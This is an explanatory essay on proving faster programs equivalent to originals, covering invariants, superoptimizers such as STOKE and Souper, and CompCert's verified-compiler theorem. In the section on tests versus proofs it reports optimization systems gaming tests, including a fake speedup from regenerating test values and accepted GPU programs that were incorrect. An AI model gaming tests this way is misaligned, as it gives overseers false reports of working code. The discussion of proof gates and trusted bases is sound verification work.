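# Proving that a faster program does the same thing: equivalence-preserving optimization and the reach of proof in self-improvement

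## What does it mean to prove that a faster program does the same thing?

Program optimization means replacing all or part of a program with code that gives the same results using less time, memory or energy. Compilers, which translate human-written code into processor instructions, do this routinely. Engineers do it by hand, and AI agents now do it too. Whoever makes the replacement needs some assurance that the results are the same, and usually gets it by testing both programs on a set of inputs and comparing the results. A mathematical proof gives stronger assurance because it covers every input, including those nobody thought to test.

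Proving that a faster program does the same thing requires an exact definition of "the same". What a program does when it runs depends on the rules of its language, and a mathematical definition of those rules is called a semantics. The semantics lets us define the program's observable behaviour, which consists of its outputs, its calls to the outside world, and whether it ever finishes. This normally excludes running time, which the optimization is meant to change. Two programs are equivalent if they have the same observable behaviour on every input. For programs f and g that only take an input and return a result, this means that f(x) = g(x) for all x.

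### One sum, two programs

Take the task of adding up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The obvious program keeps a running total:

```
total = 0
i = 1
while i <= n:
    total = total + i
    i = i + 1
return total
```

A faster program returns n(n+1)/2. For n = 1,000,000, the loop runs a million times, while the formula needs one addition, one multiplication and one halving.

The two programs are equivalent over the ordinary integers, and the proof is short. The claim is that once the loop has added the numbers up to k, the total is k(k+1)/2. At the start, k and the total are both 0, so the claim holds. If it holds for k, the next pass adds k+1, and k(k+1)/2 + (k+1) = (k+1)(k+2)/2, which is the claim for k+1. The loop stops after adding n, so it returns n(n+1)/2. A statement like this, true at the start and kept true by every pass, is called an invariant. Here, a few lines of algebra about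 the invariant prove the programs equivalent for infinitely many inputs. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write faster versions of existing functions together with proofs of equivalence. The three largest speedups, up to 128,292-fold, came from replacing loops that compute sums with closed formulas.

The same two programs can also run on a machine whose numbers have 8 bits. These numbers range from 0 to 255, and the machine replaces anything larger with its remainder after division by 256.

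| n | True sum | Loop, 8 bits | Formula, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 16 | 136 | 136 | 8 |
| 20 | 210 | 210 | 82 |
| 23 | 276 | 20 | 20 |
| 255 | 32,640 | never finishes | 0 |

At n = 20 the loop gives the right answer, 210. The formula first computes 20 × 21 = 420, which wraps to 164, and half of 164 is 82. At n = 23 the programs agree again, but neither gives the correct sum. At n = 255 the counter i can never exceed n, so the loop never ends. The algebraic proof still holds for integers, but this machine's arithmetic wraps around. Equivalence is always relative to a semantics, and a proof that uses the wrong one does not establish anything about the program that runs.

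Course notes from the University of Washington (2026) describe much the same mistake in GCC, a widely used C compiler. GCC moved the expression 2147483647 − b out of an inner loop that never ran. For negative b, the result is too large for a 32-bit integer, and in C a program in which that happens may do anything. GCC then turned a program that should have returned at once into an endless loop.

The definition must also account for programs that never finish. Software Foundations' *Program Equivalence*, a textbook chapter with machine-checked theorems, calls two programs equivalent if, from any starting state, either both run forever or both finish in the same final state. *Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures* (Godlin and Strichman, 2008) lists six definitions of equivalence, some of them weaker. Partial equivalence requires only that the two programs return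 the same value whenever both finish, so a program that never finishes is partially equivalent to every program. Full equivalence also requires that one program finishes exactly when the other does. Reactive equivalence, which suits programs that may run indefinitely, such as operating systems, requires that the two programs emit the same sequence of outputs when given the same inputs.

### Tests, proofs and what is left to trust

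The classic argument for proof is Dijkstra's, in *On the reliability of programs*. His university had a machine that multiplied 27-bit numbers, so there were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications. At 2¹⁴ per second, trying them all would have taken about 30,000 years. Any feasible set of tests covers a tiny fraction of the cases and can miss entire classes of critical ones. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and that the only way to establish correctness is to reason from the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box.

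Small input sets are an exception. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has finitely many inputs, trying them all is a proof. The 8-bit sum has 256 inputs, and testing them all would settle every case except n = 255, where the loop never ends and the tester would need a separate argument to show that. But a tester who stopped at n = 15 would have seen the formula pass every test.

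Tests are even weaker evidence when the new program's author is rewarded for passing them. Ye and colleagues cite an apparent sixfold speedup that came from regenerating the test values instead of storing them, and an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU programs that one optimization system had accepted. A proof that covers all inputs removes any advantage from knowing which inputs will be tested.

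Proofs can contain mistakes too, so a machine has to check them. A proof assistant such as Lean, which is also a programming language, breaks every proof into small steps, and a compact program called the kernel checks that each step follows from fixed rules. This check requires no understanding of why the theorem is true, and it is the same whether an expert spent a year on the proof or a random generator produced it by chance.

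The trusted base is everything outside the proof that must be correct for the guarantee to hold for the running program. In the work of Ye and colleagues, it includes Lean's kernel, Lean's compiler, the runtime (the support code that every compiled Lean program relies on), and the procedure that decides whether a submission counts. This procedure rebuilds the project in a fresh copy, so the agent cannot have altered the old function that the new one must match. It permits only three standard axioms, because an agent free to add axioms could assume the theorem it was asked to prove. It also bans the annotations that make Lean execute one piece of code while the proof is about another. The trusted base does not include the agent, but a compiler bug like GCC's could still make a program behave incorrectly even if its proof is flawless.

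### Why Rice's theorem does not stand in the way

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) proved that no general method can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Being equivalent to a given program f is such a property, so no general method can decide whether another program does the same thing as f.

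No program can correctly decide whether any two programs are equivalent, because it could then solve the halting problem. That problem is to determine whether a given program ever finishes, and no program can do so correctly in every case. Suppose f returns a result on every input. For any program a, we can build a program t that takes an input x, runs a, discards its output, and then returns f(x). If a finishes, t is equivalent to f. If a runs forever, t never returns anything, so it is not equivalent to f. A perfect equivalence tester applied to t and f would therefore reveal whether a finishes.

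Rice's theorem rules out only a method that gives a correct yes or no for every candidate. Someone who wants to replace f can do without one by accepting g when it comes with a valid proof of equivalence and keeping f in every other case. Checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends, however hard the proof was to find. Rice allowed for this in the original paper: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

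Logicians call a procedure sound if it never accepts a bad candidate, and complete if it accepts every good one. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure for checking program equivalence in general can be sound, complete and guaranteed to give an answer. Giving up completeness does little harm here, because wrongly rejecting a candidate only misses a speedup, whereas wrongly accepting one gives us a broken program. *Regression Verification*, Strichman and Godlin's short early proposal for checking new versions of software against old ones, explicitly gives up completeness to make the problem manageable, since equivalence is undecidable in general.

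A rejection, however, carries little information. As Ye and colleagues note, when a proof attempt fails, the agent cannot tell a faulty rewrite from a correct one whose proof still lacks a step. Soundness alone also doesn't make a procedure useful, since a procedure that rejects everything is sound. Its usefulness depends on how many good candidates it accepts, which is a question for experiment. There is some reason for optimism. The program t above exists only to defeat a tester, but a real candidate usually comes from someone who had a reason to think it would work, and that reason is often the beginning of a proof. Dijkstra had a similar idea when he proposed giving up on arbitrary programs and looking for the ones people can understand without excessive reasoning.

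### The old program as the specification

Proving a program correct ordinarily requires a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. Strichman and Godlin observed that describing what a piece of code should do is often as difficult as writing the code. Specifications also tend to leave things out. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be a sorted list, a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it.

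If an optimization is meant to change only a program's speed, nobody has to write a specification, because the existing program already fixes the right answer for every input. The idea comes from regression testing, the practice of running a new version of a program on old inputs and looking for changed outputs. Strichman and Godlin proposed replacing the comparison of sample outputs with a proof, and called the result regression verification. In a later article, *Regression verification*, they gave three reasons why proving two similar versions equivalent should be easier in practice than proving one of them correct from scratch. Nobody has to specify what the program should do, the problem breaks naturally into smaller ones, and the invariant comes automatically for most loops and recursive functions in practice.

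One of the 2008 proof rules by Godlin and Strichman combines small proofs about procedures into a result about whole programs. It pairs each procedure in the old program with its counterpart in the new one. Each proof involves only one pair, however large the program is, and must show that the two bodies return equal results for equal arguments. The proof may assume that calls to paired procedures with equal arguments return equal results. If the proof succeeds for every pair, then all the pairs are partially equivalent. A separate rule deals with whether they finish.

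This works best when the versions resemble each other. The loop and the formula for 1 + 2 + … + n do not, so somebody had to come up with k(k+1)/2 to prove them equal. The largest speedups tend to need harder proofs, so this idea, about twenty years old, could benefit from AI agents, which have recently become able to find difficult proofs. Ye and colleagues credit regression verification for their setting and restate it for such agents: the old function f stays fixed, the agent may try any algorithm for the new one, and the theorem to prove is always that the new function equals f.

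Using the old program as the standard makes its bugs part of the specification. In the table above, a new 8-bit program has to return 20 at n = 23 because the old loop does, even though the true sum is 276. The old program may also determine details that no user cares about, such as the last digit of a rounded result, and requiring the new program to match them rules out harmless improvements. Proofs about deliberate changes in behaviour need a different relation between the programs, such as refinement, in which the new program may settle choices that the old one left open.

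### From one step to many

Equivalence is transitive. If f(x) = g(x) for all x, and g(x) = h(x) for all x, then f(x) = h(x) for all x. Software Foundations proves this for a small programming language. It also proves that replacing part of a program with an equivalent part leaves the whole program equivalent to the original. An optimizer can therefore work on one function at a time, and after a thousand proved steps the program still behaves as it did at the beginning.

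Under weaker standards, errors can accumulate over a chain of steps. If each of 100 steps has passed tests that leave a 1% chance of an undetected error, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps are right is about 37%. If each step may shift a number by up to 1%, the shifts can add up. Exact equivalence allows no such shifts, but all the steps share one trusted base, and a flaw there could let through a bad step anywhere in the chain.

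The same argument applies when a system improves its own code. The system could use a proof gate, a rule that it may install a change only together with a checked proof of a stated property. Ye and colleagues already point in this direction. Much of Lean's compiler and standard library is written in Lean, so agents could speed up the system on which their own rewrites run, with a proof for each change. Such a system would become faster without ever behaving differently. But a better AI system usually means one that does behave differently, by correctly answering questions it used to get wrong. How much of self-improvement, then, can pass through a proof gate?

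## How does a superoptimizer find faster code and prove it equivalent?

A superoptimizer is a program that searches for the fastest code equivalent to a given fragment, usually a handful of instructions. One part proposes replacements, and another accepts a replacement only after proving that it behaves like the original. The proposals can come from anywhere, even a random number generator, because a wrong one wastes only the time it takes to reject.

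Massalin's *Superoptimizer* introduced the name "superoptimizer" in 1987. Compiler writers already used "optimizer" for programs that merely improve code, as *Denali* (Joshi, Nelson and Randall, 2001) points out, so a program that looked for the best possible code needed another word. *A Synthesizing Superoptimizer* (Sasnauskas, Chen and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea back to a 1979 paper by Fraser and adds that Fraser's equivalence checker was sound, unlike those of several later tools, which relied on tests.

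### Turning code into a formula

The check is easiest for straight-line code, in which every instruction runs exactly once. One example is clearing the lowest set bit of an 8-bit number, which means turning its rightmost 1 into a 0. This changes 12 (00001100 in binary) to 8 (00001000). The reference program computes x − (x AND −x), where AND keeps a 1 only in positions where both numbers have one. This takes three operations: a negation, an AND and a subtraction. A candidate replacement, x AND (x − 1), takes two.

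To compare the programs, the checker names every intermediate result and writes each instruction as an equation:

```
a = −x
b = x AND a
r = x − b        (result of the reference program)
c = x − 1
s = x AND c      (result of the candidate)
r ≠ s
```

Each letter stands for a row of eight bits, called a bit vector, and each equation expands into statements about single bits. Bit i of s is 1 exactly when bit i of x and bit i of c are both 1. Subtraction needs a borrow, k. For c = x − 1, cᵢ = xᵢ XOR kᵢ (XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ), where k₀ = 1 and kᵢ₊₁ = kᵢ AND NOT xᵢ. The borrow out of the eighth bit is dropped, as it is in the processor, so the formula describes the machine's wrap-around arithmetic and not the ordinary integer arithmetic that led us to the wrong conclusion about the 8-bit sum.

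The last line states that the two programs' outputs differ. The superoptimizer gives all six lines to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, bit vectors or arrays can be made true. If some x satisfies every line, the solver returns it as a counterexample, an input on which the two programs differ. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such x exists, so the programs are equivalent. *PrediPrune* (2025), a paper on reducing the number of solver calls, illustrates this with x × 2 and x << 1, which shifts the bits of x one place to the left. The solver finds no x for which they differ.

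The solver can rule out many inputs at once. It fixes a few bits, works out what the equations force the others to be, and, when it reaches a contradiction, excludes every assignment that shares the same cause. The developers of PyPy (2024), a fast implementation of Python, use the solver Z3 to show that no 8-bit x satisfies x × x = 3. This is true for every x because an even number has an even square, and an odd number's square leaves remainder 1, not 3, when divided by 8. Reasoning that covers many cases together makes the check feasible for 64-bit numbers, which have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values.

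We usually have to trust more code to accept an "unsatisfiable" answer than to accept a proof in Lean. We have to trust the solver, which is a large program, and the equations that describe each instruction. For *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers* (2006), Bansal and Aiken spent about two weeks writing such equations for Intel's Pentium processor. Some solvers can output a proof that a small program can check, and Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest using such a solver to add new optimizations to a compiler that has been proved correct.

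Undefined behaviour, where a language allows any result, changes what the solver has to look for. LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler components, has one addition instruction that wraps around on overflow and another whose result on overflow is undefined. If signed 8-bit addition wraps, x + 1 > x is false at x = 127, because 127 + 1 becomes −128, so a compiler can't replace the comparison with "true". It can do so when the program uses the other instruction, because the original result at 127 was undefined. The new program therefore has to match the old one only where the old one was defined, a relation called refinement.

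### Learning from wrong guesses

Solver calls are slow compared with running code, so most superoptimizers run each candidate on a few tests first. Suppose a search for code that clears the lowest set bit starts with the tests 0, 1, 3 and 5, and tries one-operation programs first. It soon reaches x AND 254, which always clears the last bit.

| x | Reference | x AND 254 | x AND (x − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
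| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

This candidate passes all four tests, but the solver returns x = 12, for which the reference gives 8 and the candidate gives 12. The error did not show up in the tests because every nonzero input was odd, so the lowest set bit was always the last bit. The superoptimizer adds 12 to the tests, which also rules out replacing 254 with any other constant, because input 5 requires keeping the bit worth 4 and input 12 requires clearing it. Other single arithmetic or bitwise operations already fail one of the first four tests.

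The search moves on to programs with two operations and reaches x AND (x − 1). It passes all five tests, and this time the solver finds no counterexample. The expression works because subtracting 1 turns the lowest set bit into 0 and the 0s to its right into 1s, and leaves the bits to its left unchanged. The AND then keeps only the 1s that x and x − 1 share.

Researchers call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The solver can make the guesses as well as check them. In Souper, the superoptimizer that Sasnauskas and colleagues built, the solver receives a set of instructions and has to connect them and choose constants so that the resulting program is right on the inputs collected so far. In a separate query, the solver then checks whether that program is right on all inputs. Souper first looks for a replacement that needs no new instructions, then for one that needs a single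 instruction, and so on. Letting the solver choose constants helps because plain enumeration handles them badly. Regehr, one of Souper's creators, notes that there are too many to enumerate. A 32-bit constant has over four billion possible values.

### Trying every program and keeping the results

Massalin's search tried every program, shortest first, for the Motorola 68020, a 1980s processor. It found a program that computes the sign of a number, which is 1 for positive numbers, 0 for zero and −1 for negative numbers. The C compiler used nine instructions for this, and a clever programmer could write it in six. The search's version has four instructions and no comparisons or jumps.

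The code uses the carry flag, a bit in which the processor records overflow from the previous addition or subtraction. Doubling x moves its sign bit into the carry. Subtracting a second register from itself, and then subtracting the carry, leaves −1 in that register if x was negative and 0 otherwise. Negating the doubled x then sets the carry unless x was zero. Finally, doubling the second register and adding the carry gives −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative x, 0 + 0 = 0 for zero, and 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive x.

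The first version of Massalin's superoptimizer compared programs as Boolean formulas. This showed exactly whether they were equivalent, but it could check only about 40 candidates a second, which was enough for programs of three instructions. Testing candidates on chosen inputs raised the rate to 50,000 a second, making it possible to find 12-instruction programs in several hours. Massalin then stopped using the formulas, inspected the programs that passed the tests by hand, and reported never having found a wrong one.

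Bansal and Aiken, by contrast, found that a number of candidates passed their 18 tests but then failed an exact check with a solver. Random inputs rarely reach special cases. For example, two random 32-bit numbers are almost never equal, so code that always returns "not equal" will pass nearly any random test of an equality comparison.

Their system also collected instruction sequences from compiled programs, searched for faster equivalents to all of them at once, and stored each proved pair as a rewrite rule that an optimizer could look up without repeating the search. Even with a limited choice of registers and constants, Intel's instruction set allowed 5,453 one-instruction programs, 29 million of two instructions and 162.1 billion of three. Counting programs that differed only in naming as one and dropping redundant instructions cut the three-instruction total to 3.11 billion. At 500,000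 sequences a second, the system could search these in less than two hours, but adding a fourth instruction would have taken months on the same machine.

The stored rules could replace up to six instructions with up to three. They made small array-processing loops 1.7 to 10 times faster than GCC's output, partly by using instructions that process several numbers at once. On SPEC CINT2000, a standard collection of larger programs, the speedups were only 1–5%. Rules learned from SPEC alone carried over to the Firefox browser, where they captured 97% of the available optimizations.

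*EPSO* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same plan to BPF bytecode, the language of small programs that users load into the Linux kernel for tasks such as filtering network traffic. The kernel rejects programs that are too long or that its safety checker cannot approve, so a rewrite can be equivalent to the original and still be unusable. EPSO tests each candidate, checks it against the kernel's safety rules, and only then calls the solver. Its 795 rules made programs 24.37% shorter on average than the output of Clang, LLVM's C compiler, and cut the running time of some network programs by 6.60% on average.

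A stored rule may apply only to the constants in the code where the search found it. One such rule replaces ((x XOR 173) AND 94) XOR 57 with (x AND 94) XOR 53. The number 53 is (173 AND 94) XOR 57, and the rule works for any three constants if the fourth is computed this way. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used language models to propose such generalizations and Alive2, a solver-based checker for LLVM code, to verify them. Their system generalized 90 of 102 rules. Of the 81 rules that involved only integers, it generalized 74, while Hydra, an earlier tool based on enumeration, generalized 35.

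### Rewriting with known equations

The Denali system of Joshi and colleagues never generates a wrong program, provided its equations are right. It starts from the expression to be computed and applies equations from a file of axioms. In r × 4 + 1, for example, a shift can replace the multiplication because one axiom is 4 = 2² and another is k × 2ⁿ = k << n. A third axiom describes an Alpha processor instruction that multiplies by four and adds in a single step, so one instruction can compute the whole expression.

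Denali keeps all these versions in an E-graph, a data structure that groups expressions of equal value. Because the choices multiply, a graph whose size is proportional to n can represent on the order of 2ⁿ ways of computing the same result. A solver decides whether any of them can run in, say, eight clock cycles. Denali then tries four cycles if one can, or sixteen if none can, and continues until it finds the smallest number that works. In this query, "unsatisfiable" means that the graph contains no program that fast.

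Denali's equivalence proof is the chain of axioms, so the roughly 700 lines of axioms are part of the trusted base. The axioms also limit what Denali can find. In *Stochastic Superoptimization*, Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012) doubted that an expert would have thought of the axiom needed for their best result.

### Random search with a proof at the end

Schkufza and colleagues replaced systematic search with a random walk through the space of programs in their superoptimizer, STOKE. At each step, STOKE changes the current program by replacing an operation or an operand, swapping two instructions, or replacing or deleting a whole instruction. It then computes a score, where lower is better, from the new program's incorrectness and estimated running time. To measure incorrectness, STOKE runs the program on 32 tests, counts the output bits that differ from the reference program's, and adds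 penalties for errors such as illegal memory accesses. To estimate running time, it adds up the typical delays of the instructions.

If the cost does not rise, STOKE accepts the change. If it does rise, STOKE accepts the change with probability

exp(−β × (new cost − old cost)),

where β is 0.1. A program that is 10 points worse has a 37% chance of acceptance, and one that is 50 points worse has a chance below 1%. Accepting some bad changes keeps the walk from getting stuck at a program that no single change can improve.

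STOKE counts wrong bits, which gives partial credit to programs that are nearly right. It also gives credit for a correct value in the wrong register, and without this it did little better than a purely random search on its main benchmark. The solver is too slow to guide the search because it could check fewer than 100 candidates a second, while STOKE could run almost 500,000 tests a second. STOKE therefore calls the solver only for candidates that pass every test, and turns any counterexample into a new test.

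The main benchmark was Montgomery multiplication, an arithmetic routine from the encryption library OpenSSL. Starting from 116 lines of unoptimized code, STOKE found an 11-instruction version. It ran 1.6 times as fast as the code GCC produced at its highest optimization level, and slightly faster than assembly code written by an expert. GCC's code performs four multiplications and combines the results, while STOKE's uses one instruction that produces the full 128-bit product.

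No sequence of small equivalence-preserving changes leads from GCC's version to STOKE's. STOKE found its version by starting from random instructions. It first searched for any correct program, ignoring speed, and then made the correct programs faster. Each phase had 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 dual-core processors. A proof of equivalence only has to cover the original program and the final one, so the search can pass through any number of incorrect programs.

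Partial credit can also mislead the search. In one benchmark, the program must round a number up to the next power of two. The right answer always has a single 1 bit, so a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong per test. STOKE could not build a correct program from scratch for this and two similar benchmarks out of 25 bit-manipulation tasks, although it could still improve the original code.

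### Superoptimizers in compilers

Souper works on LLVM's intermediate language, into which compilers translate a program before producing instructions for a particular processor. This lets it use facts from the surrounding code. In one example, a C function adds 3, 2, 1 or 0 to a number, depending on the number's remainder after division by 4, and returns the last two bits of the sum. Souper proves that the result is always 3 and replaces the computation with that constant.

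While compiling LLVM itself, Souper found about 7,900 distinct optimizations and applied them 85,000 times. The resulting Clang compiler was 4.4% smaller but about 2% slower, which shows that proving code equivalent does not guarantee that it is faster. Sasnauskas and colleagues could not explain the slowdown. The first compilation with Souper often takes 5 to 25 times as long as usual, though stored results make later ones much faster. Developers of LLVM and of Microsoft's C++ compiler have also manually added optimizations that Souper suggested.

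*Minotaur* (2023) extends this approach to vector instructions, which operate on several numbers at once and which Souper cannot handle. It formally verifies every optimization, and it sped up the SPEC CPU 2017 programs by 1.5% on average and 4.5% at most. Gains on whole programs tend to be this small because the compiler has already optimized the code and the superoptimizer works on only a small piece of it at a time.

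### Learned search

AlphaDev, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to build short sorting routines in assembly code. It checked the routines by running them on test inputs and comparing the results with the correctly sorted values. For code this simple, tests can amount to a proof. A routine that only compares and moves values treats (3, 8, 5) exactly as it treats (10, 90, 40), because the values have the same relative order. Three values can be ordered in only 13 ways, counting ties, so 13 tests, one for each ordering, cover every possible input. This reasoning fails if the routine also does arithmetic on the values, but its instructions show whether it does.

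Most programs do not reduce to so few cases. *Learning to Superoptimize Real-world Programs* (2021) combined a learned search with tests and two solver-based verifiers, because tests do not cover every input and the verifiers do not always handle loops.

### Memory and loops

Processors have a small, fixed set of registers, but a program can compute a memory address as it runs, so two instructions may or may not refer to the same location. Massalin's Boolean formulas could not handle this even for a machine with 256 bytes of memory. Bansal and Aiken added a condition for each pair of reads that if the addresses are equal, the values must be equal. Reads that follow writes need similar comparisons, so the formula grows quickly with the number of memory accesses.

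Other superoptimizers simplify the problem. Souper has no model of memory, so its analysis stops wherever a program loads a value from memory. STOKE models memory but assumes that addresses on the stack, where a function keeps its temporary values, are at fixed distances from a known pointer. STOKE's solver could not handle two or more 64-bit multiplications or divisions, so STOKE treats each of these operations as an unknown function that returns equal results for equal inputs. This approximation can prevent a valid proof but cannot cause STOKE to accept a wrong program.

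Loops are harder because the proof needs an equation for every instruction that runs, and a loop may run any number of times. Unrolling a loop copies its body a fixed number of times, but the proof then covers only runs within that bound. Regehr calls this approach unsound for superoptimization. For example, unrolling the loop in the 8-bit sum 15 times would have missed every input on which the loop and the formula disagree.

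STOKE optimizes only the straight-line pieces of a loop. On a loop that doubles every number in a linked list, its code was slower than GCC's. GCC's code kept the current position in a register between iterations. STOKE optimized a single iteration in isolation, so its code stored the position in memory and loaded it again each time.

A proof that covers any number of loop passes needs an invariant that relates the two programs. *Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking* (Churchill, Padon and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for finding such invariants automatically. In its example, program f flips the bits of every number in an array, one number per pass. Program g flips two numbers per pass, after first handling a single number if the array's length is odd. If g's loop runs n times, f's runs either 2n or 2n + 1 times, so a proof cannot pair their passes one to one.

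Their method runs both programs on test inputs and looks for moments at which they have reached the same place in the array. Each number occupies four bytes, so this happens when

(start of the array) + 4i = (g's current address),

where i is f's counter. From these matched moments it infers what else holds: both programs have the same number of elements left to process, and the contents of memory are identical. The solver then has to prove that this relation survives every step. Two passes of f move it forward by two elements, or eight bytes, and so does one pass of g. Both programs have flipped the same two numbers, and both have two fewer left. The solver must also rule out the possibility that one program stops while the other continues.

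The method uses tests only to guess the invariant, so a bad set of tests cannot make it accept a wrong program. When no guessed invariant works, which can happen because the tests were bad, the method returns "unknown". Churchill and colleagues used it to verify 56 loops that GCC and Clang had converted to vector instructions, as well as the GNU C library's hand-optimized version of strlen, a function that measures the length of a text string.

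### Wider reach, with and without proof

*Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha, 2026) applies the solver to larger programs by dropping the search for new code. Its tool instead removes safety checks that can never fail. In a Swift program that computes a cryptographic hash, a loop counter t runs from 16 to 63, and each pass checks that t − 16 is a valid position in an array of 64 numbers. It always is, because t − 16 stays between 0 and 47. LLVM's analyses had separately found the range of t and the length of the array, but no part of the compiler combined the two facts. The solver uses both to prove that the check cannot fail, so the compiler can delete it. If the solver finds a possible failure or gives no answer, the check stays.

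Removing checks also lets the compiler apply further optimizations. A matrix multiplication in the language Julia became 3.78 times as fast. For checks that might fail on some inputs, the tool looks for a condition the program can test once before the loop. If the condition holds, the program runs a copy of the loop without checks, and otherwise it runs the original. This made a Julia compression program 4.01 times as fast. The tool removed more safety checks than Souper did, in much less time, but it can only make kinds of changes that the compiler already supports.

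Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *SuperCoder*, searched for faster code without proving it equivalent to the original. They trained a language model to rewrite whole assembly programs, including loops, with an average length of 130 lines. During training, the reward was zero if a program failed any test and equal to its speedup if it passed them all. On 200 programs held back from training, 95.0% of the model's versions passed all their tests. The average speedup was 1.46 times over GCC's most optimized output, with failures counted as no speedup.

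Each of these programs had about nine tests. The tests ran 96.2% of the lines in the original programs but only 87.3% of the branches, the alternative paths that a program can take at a decision. A rewrite could behave wrongly on an untested path and still pass. The 95.0% is therefore an upper limit on the share of rewrites that are equivalent to the originals.

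## How can a compiler be proved correct once for every program?

A superoptimizer has to prove each replacement separately, and its solver often fails on memory and loops. Another approach is to prove one theorem about the compiler that covers every program it translates. Leroy presented such a theorem for CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), and described the compiler's second half in more detail in *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009).

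Leroy was concerned with safety-critical software, such as the programs that fly aircraft. Engineers sometimes prove properties of such a program's source code, but a compiler bug can invalidate those proofs without anyone noticing. Some companies therefore turned off all compiler optimizations and reviewed the assembly code by hand, which was expensive and made the programs slow.

### The theorem

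Let S ⇓ B mean that program S can run with observable behaviour B. In CompCert, a behaviour records whether the program finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong" by doing something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. It also records every call to the outside world, with its arguments and result.

It would be too strict to require that the source program S and the compiled program C have exactly the same behaviours. C sometimes leaves the order of evaluation open, and the compiler has to pick one. A compiler may also delete a division whose result is never used, even if the program would have divided by zero there. The theorem is therefore a refinement:

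If Comp(S) = OK(C) and S is safe, then for every B, C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B.

Comp(S) = OK(C) means that compilation succeeded and produced C, and "safe" means that no possible behaviour of S goes wrong. If the compiler succeeds and the source program has no undefined behaviour, then the compiled program does only what the source program allowed. CompCert 3.17 also guarantees that the compiled version of an unsafe program can depart from the source only after the source has done something undefined. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ports CompCert 3.17 from the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) to Lean.

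The theorem guarantees soundness but not completeness, so Leroy leaves it to testing to show which programs the compiler accepts.

The theorem implies that any specification of observable behaviour that holds for a safe source program also holds for the compiled one. Leroy considered proving a weaker property, that the compiler preserves one given specification. If that specification were "print a prime number", the compiler could replace a program that prints 7 with one that prints 11. But the proof would depend on the specification and might have to be redone whenever it changed, whereas the stronger theorem covers every specification.

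### Matching two runs step by step

A compiler works in passes, each of which makes one kind of change. To prove a pass correct, we compare a run of the program before the pass with a run of the program after it. The state of a running program consists of its position in the code, the values in its registers and the contents of its memory. A simulation relation, written ~, specifies which states of the two programs correspond. The proof has to show that the starting states correspond, that the programs return the same result if they finish in corresponding states, and that the following diagram always holds:

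```
before the pass:    S1 ---- one step ----> S2
                    |                      |
                    ~                      ~
                    |                      |
after the pass:     T1 ---- some steps --> T2
```

Suppose states S1 and T1 correspond, and S1 steps to S2. We must show that T1 can step to some T2 that corresponds to S2, with the same calls to the outside world along the way. Induction extends the match from one step to a whole run.

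This argument is a forward simulation, which shows that every behaviour of a safe source program S is also a behaviour of the compiled program C. The theorem needs the opposite direction, that every behaviour of C is also a behaviour of S, because C might have behaviours that S never allowed. This follows from the forward simulation if C is deterministic, meaning that it has only one possible behaviour. Suppose C ⇓ B′. The program S has some behaviour B, and the forward simulation gives C ⇓ B. Since C has only one behaviour, B′ = B, and therefore S ⇓ B′.

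Leroy could prove determinism fairly easily because the target is a single-threaded assembly language. The proof also assumes a deterministic environment, in which the program's earlier outputs determine its next input. Proving the backward direction directly would have been harder because one source step often becomes several instructions, and partway through them the compiled program may be in a state that matches no source state.

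Passes that delete instructions need an extra condition. If the new program may take no step while the old one takes one, the diagram could hold even for a pass that replaced an endless loop with a program stuck at its first instruction. Leroy therefore assigns a measure, such as a non-negative whole number, to each state of the old program and requires the measure to fall whenever the new program takes no step. Such a number can fall only finitely many times in a row, so the new program must eventually take a step.

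### One pass in detail

Constant propagation replaces computations whose results the compiler can work out in advance. Here is a small example:

```
     before                     after
1    a = 6                      a = 6
2    b = a × 7                  b = 42
3    c = x + b                  c = x + 42
4    if b > 40, go to 6         go to 6
5    c = 0                      c = 0
6    return c                   return c
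```

The pass first analyses the code, recording either a constant or "unknown" for each variable before each line. Before line 2 it records a = 6, and before line 3 it also records b = 42. The input x is unknown throughout.

Two states correspond if both programs are on the same line with the same values in their variables and memory, and those values agree with the analysis. Suppose the programs are in corresponding states before line 2. Then a is 6, as the analysis says, so the old program computes 6 × 7 = 42, and the new program sets b to 42 directly. Both are now on line 3 with the same values, which agree with the analysis that b = 42, so the states correspond again.

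At line 3, x + b equals x + 42 for every x. At line 4, the old program tests whether 42 > 40 and jumps to line 6, while the new program jumps there without the test. Each step of the old program matches exactly one step of the new program, which Leroy calls a lock-step simulation. Line 5 can no longer run, but this pass leaves it in place, and later passes remove it.

CompCert's proof applies this argument to each kind of instruction, so it covers every program. It includes a lemma that arithmetic done during compilation gives the same result as arithmetic done when the program runs. The lemma would be false for a compiler that replaced 200 + 100 with 300 on an 8-bit machine, because the processor would compute 44.

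### Joining the passes

In 2009 CompCert had 14 passes and 8 intermediate languages between C and assembly code. Each language has its own semantics, which defines what the program does at that stage. Refinement, like equivalence, is transitive, so if each pass preserves the behaviour of safe programs, the whole compiler does too. Someone who adds an optimization has to prove only that optimization correct, because the existing proofs cover the rest.

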